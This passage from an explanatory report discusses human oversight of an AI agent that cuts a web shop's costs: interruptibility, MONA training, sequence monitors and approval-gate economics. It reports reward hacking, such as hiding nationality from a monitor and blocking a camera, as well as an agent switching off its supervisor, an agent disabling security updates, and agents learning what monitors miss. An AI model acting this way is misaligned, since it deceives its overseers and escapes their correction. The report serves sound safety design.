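We can treat the warehouse robot's shutdown as an action that a person forces on it, and ignore the discount γ on later rewards. Sarsa learns from the action actually taken, which is worth 1 when the robot carries a box and 0 when someone shuts it down. It therefore values a trip outside at 0.5 and learns to stay inside. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, carrying a box, so it values the trip at 1 however often people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by having it learn from an action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one a person forced.

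Their proof requires the controller to keep trying every action in every state, so at first some interruptions have to fail, although their chance of success can rise towards certainty. This condition suits a security gate badly, because the shop can't let the controller shorten the logs even occasionally in order to learn. The shop could meet the condition in a simulation before connecting the controller to the live system.

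The proof for Q-learning also assumes a limited number of states, each with its own stored estimates. Some autoscalers use a neural-network version of Q-learning, which the proof doesn't directly cover. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour without estimating the value of each action. Developers often use these methods for reinforcement learning in language models, so the result covers some trained controllers but not the shop's agent.

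A controller trained to ignore interruptions also learns nothing from them. It would value option C as highly after a hundred refusals as before the first, so the administrator would have to keep refusing it.

The form of an intervention may also matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy simulation in which a learning agent can switch off its supervisor. The agent frequently learned to do so in the versions where she stopped it, but almost never in those where she corrected it. Five runs of each version in a toy world are weak evidence about commercial agents. Still, it would take the shop little effort to return a refused request with an acceptable alternative.

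### Training one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues tested a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") on language models. Suppose the shop's agent writes a summary of a firewall merge for the administrator, then carries out the merge if she approves. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the summary with the savings that follow, so if leaving out the four extra machines makes approval more likely, training will reinforce summaries that leave them out.

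MONA handles the same task like this:

1. The agent writes the summary.
2. An overseer rates how useful the summary seems for the rest of the job, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training reinforces or discourages the summary using only that rating and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes its next step, which training scores separately. None of the savings from the merge count towards the summary.

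Ordinary training maximises *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step. MONA maximises only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves of steps that prepare for later ones. But it has no incentive to learn a plan whose value the overseer can't see.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks.

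| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Very easy tests and poor programs | Lower measured reward but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Nationality hidden in the summary | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | One box blocked the camera, and the agent collected the reward twice | One box in the hole |

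The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. In the loan data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which the monitor did not detect. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

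These gains disappeared when the overseer's approval depended on results. In one test, where a fixed model finished the loan task and the outcome determined the approval, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. At the shop, the overseer should therefore rate a summary before learning how much the merge saved.

An agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because the method gives up plans that the overseer can't understand, including good ones. For example, MONA would probably not have found a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because even experts first took the move for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues, who give this example, would start with better monitoring and don't generally recommend MONA for today's systems, except where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable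 and nobody fully trusts the monitor. That exception reasonably covers an agent that can change security settings.

MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, because a summary that wrongly convinces her a merge is harmless still earns a high rating. So each step has to be small enough for her to judge properly. Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either, since a model may have learned bad habits elsewhere in its training.

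*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the box-pushing experiment, confirmed the published difference between the two methods, and added several ways for software to learn the approval rating. This supports the original result for a simple controller on a small grid. For language models, the evidence still comes from two tasks of two steps each, but a commercial agent may take hundreds. The shop also can't retrain a model it rents, so it would have to ask the vendor how the agent learned.

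### Judging whole sequences of actions

A monitor that checks live actions one at a time can miss what they are leading to, although scoring steps separately is useful in training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model often kept trying when it reached limits where earlier models had stopped, and that the company paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

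At the shop, such a monitor would compare what the agent can do now with what it could do when the owners set it up. After the two changes to the "reports" role, it would show that the agent had gained access to customer records, even if the approvals were months apart. It would also help with the nearest unblocked strategy, because it compares effects. Whether the agent removes the standby or shrinks it until it's useless, the shop has no working replacement, and a test that switches traffic to the standby would reveal this.

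The monitor can only compare effects that someone has thought to measure. If nobody checks how recent the standby's data is, an agent that updates it once a month will pass. Long records also take more effort to review, and a sequence that looks suspicious may be an ordinary repair that took several attempts.

The owners should also keep the monitor's verdicts out of the agent's training score, at least under ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent penalised whenever the monitor catches it may learn to stay within limits, but it may also learn which sequences of actions the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

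## Which decisions are worth a person's time

If the web shop's administrator has to approve every change the agent makes, she will soon approve most of them without reading, but options C to F can go ahead without her if no change needs her approval. The owners can decide which changes to send her by comparing the harm a review is likely to prevent with the time it takes.

### A rule for asking

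A review prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the reviewer refuses it. It uses up her time, delays the savings, and sometimes blocks a harmless change. So asking is worthwhile if

chance of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong refusals

Suppose a harmful change would cost the shop 500,000 dollars and a review takes 5 dollars' worth of the administrator's time. Suppose also that she catches 13.6% of harmful changes, the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers.

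| Chance of harm | Average loss without review (dollars) | Value of asking (dollars) | Worth a 5-dollar review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 68 | Yes |
| 1 in 13,600 | 37 | 5 | Break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.68 | No |

The other two costs, delay and mistaken refusals, can change the answer. Option E, the firewall merge, saves 1,000 dollars a month, so a day's wait costs about 33 dollars. If the administrator refuses 5% of harmless merges and each mistake costs a month's savings, that adds 50 dollars on average. With both included, asking costs 88 dollars, more than the 68 it is worth at a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. But if she caught half of the harmful merges, asking would be worth 250 dollars. When asking about a serious change costs more than it is worth, the owners should first see whether they can improve the review.

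*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI system that can consult a person before acting. When the person can only shut the action down, asking is worthwhile only if the loss averted minus the cost of overseeing, multiplied by the chance of harm, exceeds the cost of asking. If the person wouldn't step in, asking adds a cost and prevents no harm. The shop is in that position if its administrator approves everything.

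*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks instead what share of an agent's actions should go unreviewed. If each error does its harm separately, the answer is all or nothing, depending on whether the average harm *h* exceeds the review cost *c*. If errors build on earlier unreviewed errors at a rate β, and *h* is below *c*, the best unreviewed share is

(*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*)

as long as this is no more than 1. In one example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best share is 78%, so people review about a fifth of the actions. The formula treats all actions as equally risky and assumes that review removes the harm. An operator who can tell which fifth is riskiest should do better than the formula suggests, and one with a careless reviewer will do worse.

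### Why more prompts can catch fewer dangerous actions

The rule so far treats the catch rate as fixed, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people may review less well when requests are too frequent or rushed. Among Anthropic's testers, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose the shop's agent makes ten dangerous requests. The administrator catches 1.7 of them on average if she sees them while she is fresh, but 0.5 if they come at the end of a long run of routine requests. To make up the difference, the routine run would have to contain another 24 dangerous requests, also caught at a rate of 5%. These rates come from a study of coding commands, so they only illustrate the effect.

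Each routine prompt takes the reviewer's time and also raises the expected loss from later requests. If her catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. Suppose the next serious request, if she misses it, has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, for an expected loss of $5,000. Each routine prompt before it then adds $12 to the expected loss, more than twice the $5 it costs to review the prompt.

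Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a reviewer becomes less reliable when given too many requests. The simulation used 125 possible actions by a coding agent and deliberately included many that are hard to judge. Software scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching capacity, which is a set number of requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%.

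| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and that confirming it would require a study of real people. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. The simulation still shows that an operator can't assume the strictest gate is the safest.

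Choosing which actions to send to a person requires judgement. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one labelled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. The shop's owners should decide in advance how cautious to be with each type of change, because an administrator deciding case by case may judge similar changes differently from one day to the next.

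Administrators' time is best spent on requests where the answer could go either way, so they can remove prompts whose answer they already know. If they would never let the agent switch off encryption, a fixed constraint can forbid it, and nobody has to refuse it every month. If they would always allow a change, they can add it to the safe list of changes that need no approval.

### Sorting the six options

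Even for those requests, a person doesn't have to do all the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for deciding which parts of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be fully manual, fully automatic or somewhere in between.

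For the firewall merge, the agent can gather the 400 rules, and a separate program can work out which connections would change. The administrator decides whether to go ahead, and the gateway then applies the new file. She only has to make the decision, so the shop can automate the other three functions heavily and still keep human sign-off.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests deciding which choices need a person by looking at whether an action is reversible, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, what the action costs and whether it is new. The confidence and cost tests are weak for a cost-cutting agent, because it can be confident but wrong about what its owners want, and a change that saves money will pass a test for expensive actions. The table uses reversibility, reach and the owners' uncertainty about the result.

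| Option | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Main uncertainty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: smaller machines at night | Yes, in minutes | The web servers | A sudden rush of customers | The agent, within limits |
| B: remove the standby copy | Yes, but perhaps too late | The whole shop | When the main system will next fail | A person |
| C: keep logs for 30 days | The setting, but not the deleted entries | Every later investigation | Whether a break-in has gone unnoticed | A person |
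| D: no internal encryption | The setting, but not what an intruder has read | All internal services | Whether an intruder is already inside | Nobody; forbid it |
| E: merge firewall rules | The rules, but not any theft they allowed | Newly admitted machines | Little, once a program lists the connections | The agent if access stays the same or shrinks without blocking anything needed; otherwise a person |
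| F: wider permissions | The permission, but not how the service used it | One service and the data it can reach | Who controls the service | A person |

For C to F, restoring a setting doesn't undo what happened while it was weaker, so an agent is wrong to call these changes reversible just because it can switch them back. The shop can sometimes make a change easier to undo, for example by moving old logs to cheaper storage instead of deleting them, or by switching the standby off for a week before removing it. Option B would still need sign-off, because the shop would have no working standby during that week.

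*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and proposes relaxing approval for agents that prove reliable. Relaxing approval works better when the possible loss is small. For a loss of 500,000 dollars, the break-even chance of harm calculated earlier was 1 in 13,600. An agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of making about 41,000 changes without causing harm, so at sixty changes a month, the shop would need 57 years without harm to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower. For a loss of 5,000 dollars, about 400 changes would be enough, which would take seven months.

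### When waiting is the danger

Delay usually costs the shop little, except during an attack. Suppose an alarm at 3 a.m. suggests that someone is using a stolen login to copy customer records. In this invented example, only one such alarm in five is real, a real theft costs the shop 10,000 dollars a minute, and the administrator takes 15 minutes to wake up and answer.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false (dollars) | Average cost of acting at once (dollars) | Average cost of waiting (dollars) |
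|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the login | 500 | 400 | 30,000 |
| Disconnect the customer database | 60,000 | 48,000 | 30,000 |

The system should suspend the login immediately, because a mistaken suspension would do little harm and waiting could let the theft continue. Disconnecting the database would close the shop, so that step should wait for her approval, particularly as suspending the login may already have stopped the theft.

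The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes a similar division of decisions in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). AI runs prepared response plans at machine speed, while people keep control of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI proposes how to contain the attack and a person reviews the proposal. Recovery steps that destroy something or can't be undone, such as rolling back data, also need a person's approval.

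### Letting a system tighten security alone

In some cases, a system can safely tighten security by itself and need sign-off only to loosen it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends a limited version of this, in which an agent automatically loses permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Removing permissions this way is usually safe at the shop, because the agent there mainly saves money and the savings can wait.

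Tightening some security settings can do damage. A new firewall rule may block customers along with an attacker, and disconnecting a controller may stop a factory. False alarms make such damage common. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate logins, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A system that locked every flagged account would mostly lock out legitimate users.

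The rule is riskier still when the agent has a cost target. An agent that can block traffic without asking could cut the shop's bill by turning customers away, since fewer visitors need fewer machines. The power to tighten security should therefore belong to a separate program that isn't rewarded for lower traffic.

It isn't always clear which setting is tighter. Option C leaves investigators with less evidence, but the shop also stores less personal data for a thief to steal. A solver can determine which access rules are tighter, but it can't do the same for log retention, so any change to retention should go to a person.

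Every mistaken block creates a request to undo it. If the system makes 20 blocks a day and 18 are wrong, the administrator faces 18 justified requests to loosen security, and may also lift one of the two correct blocks out of habit. The shop could let each block expire after an hour, which restores a setting that someone has already approved. That makes sense for a customer's login, but an administrator's login should stay locked until a person has checked it, because an intruder could wait out the hour.

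### Advice from security agencies

Mistaken restrictions are a particular concern in industrial control, where software runs physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cyber security agency CISA with partners in six other countries, warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause needless downtime or accidents. CISA advises operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, and considers language models almost certainly unsuitable for decisions about physical safety. An AI-controlled process should also be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

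This advice is hard to follow if a person must approve every adjustment. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. For AI that actively updates control logic, CISA suggests in voluntary guidance that people be brought in at particular points, such as when the process crosses a safety threshold or changes state. The cooling trials used a similar arrangement.

CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released their guidance on agents on 1 May. It includes an example much like the shop's problem, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that:

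- system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval;
- a person approves high-impact actions beforehand, including system resets and the deletion of critical records;
- any request to delete logs waits until a person has reviewed it.

The third recommendation is relevant to option C, but an agent could get around a narrow version of it. If the gate checks only for deletion commands, the agent can change the retention period and let the storage system delete the entries. The shop should apply the rule to both deletion commands and changes to the retention period.

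The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and add a human approver for high-stakes ones. Several agents may miss the same problem, so the shop should be cautious about classing any security change as moderate-stakes. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that agents should gain autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

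If the shop followed this advice strictly, it wouldn't give a cost agent a general-purpose command line. It could still use a cost agent for option A. The agencies base their advice on expert judgement rather than measurements, and they don't say how many approvals a person can handle or what catch rate to expect.

### What approvals cost in practice

Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, because teams that adopted it may already have been more productive or had work that suits long unattended runs. More submissions also may not mean more useful software. A company could test this by assigning teams to approval modes at random and comparing how much working code they release.

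Vorwerck (2026) adds in another Anthropic article, *Running auto mode in production*, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure measures how often people have to step in, so Claude may not get nine times as much done.

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed still make some decisions themselves. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Both reserve human review for actions where a mistake would be serious, but Anthropic chose these customers, so their practices can't show how most teams behave.

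The same division would cost the shop little. If the administrator spent half an hour on each of options B to F, at 100 dollars an hour, the reviews would cost 250 dollars, and a day's wait would cost up to another 550. The combined cost is less than 5% of the 16,500 dollars the five options could save in their first month. Reviewing option A at 5 dollars a time would cost 300 dollars every month, not counting the savings lost to delay.
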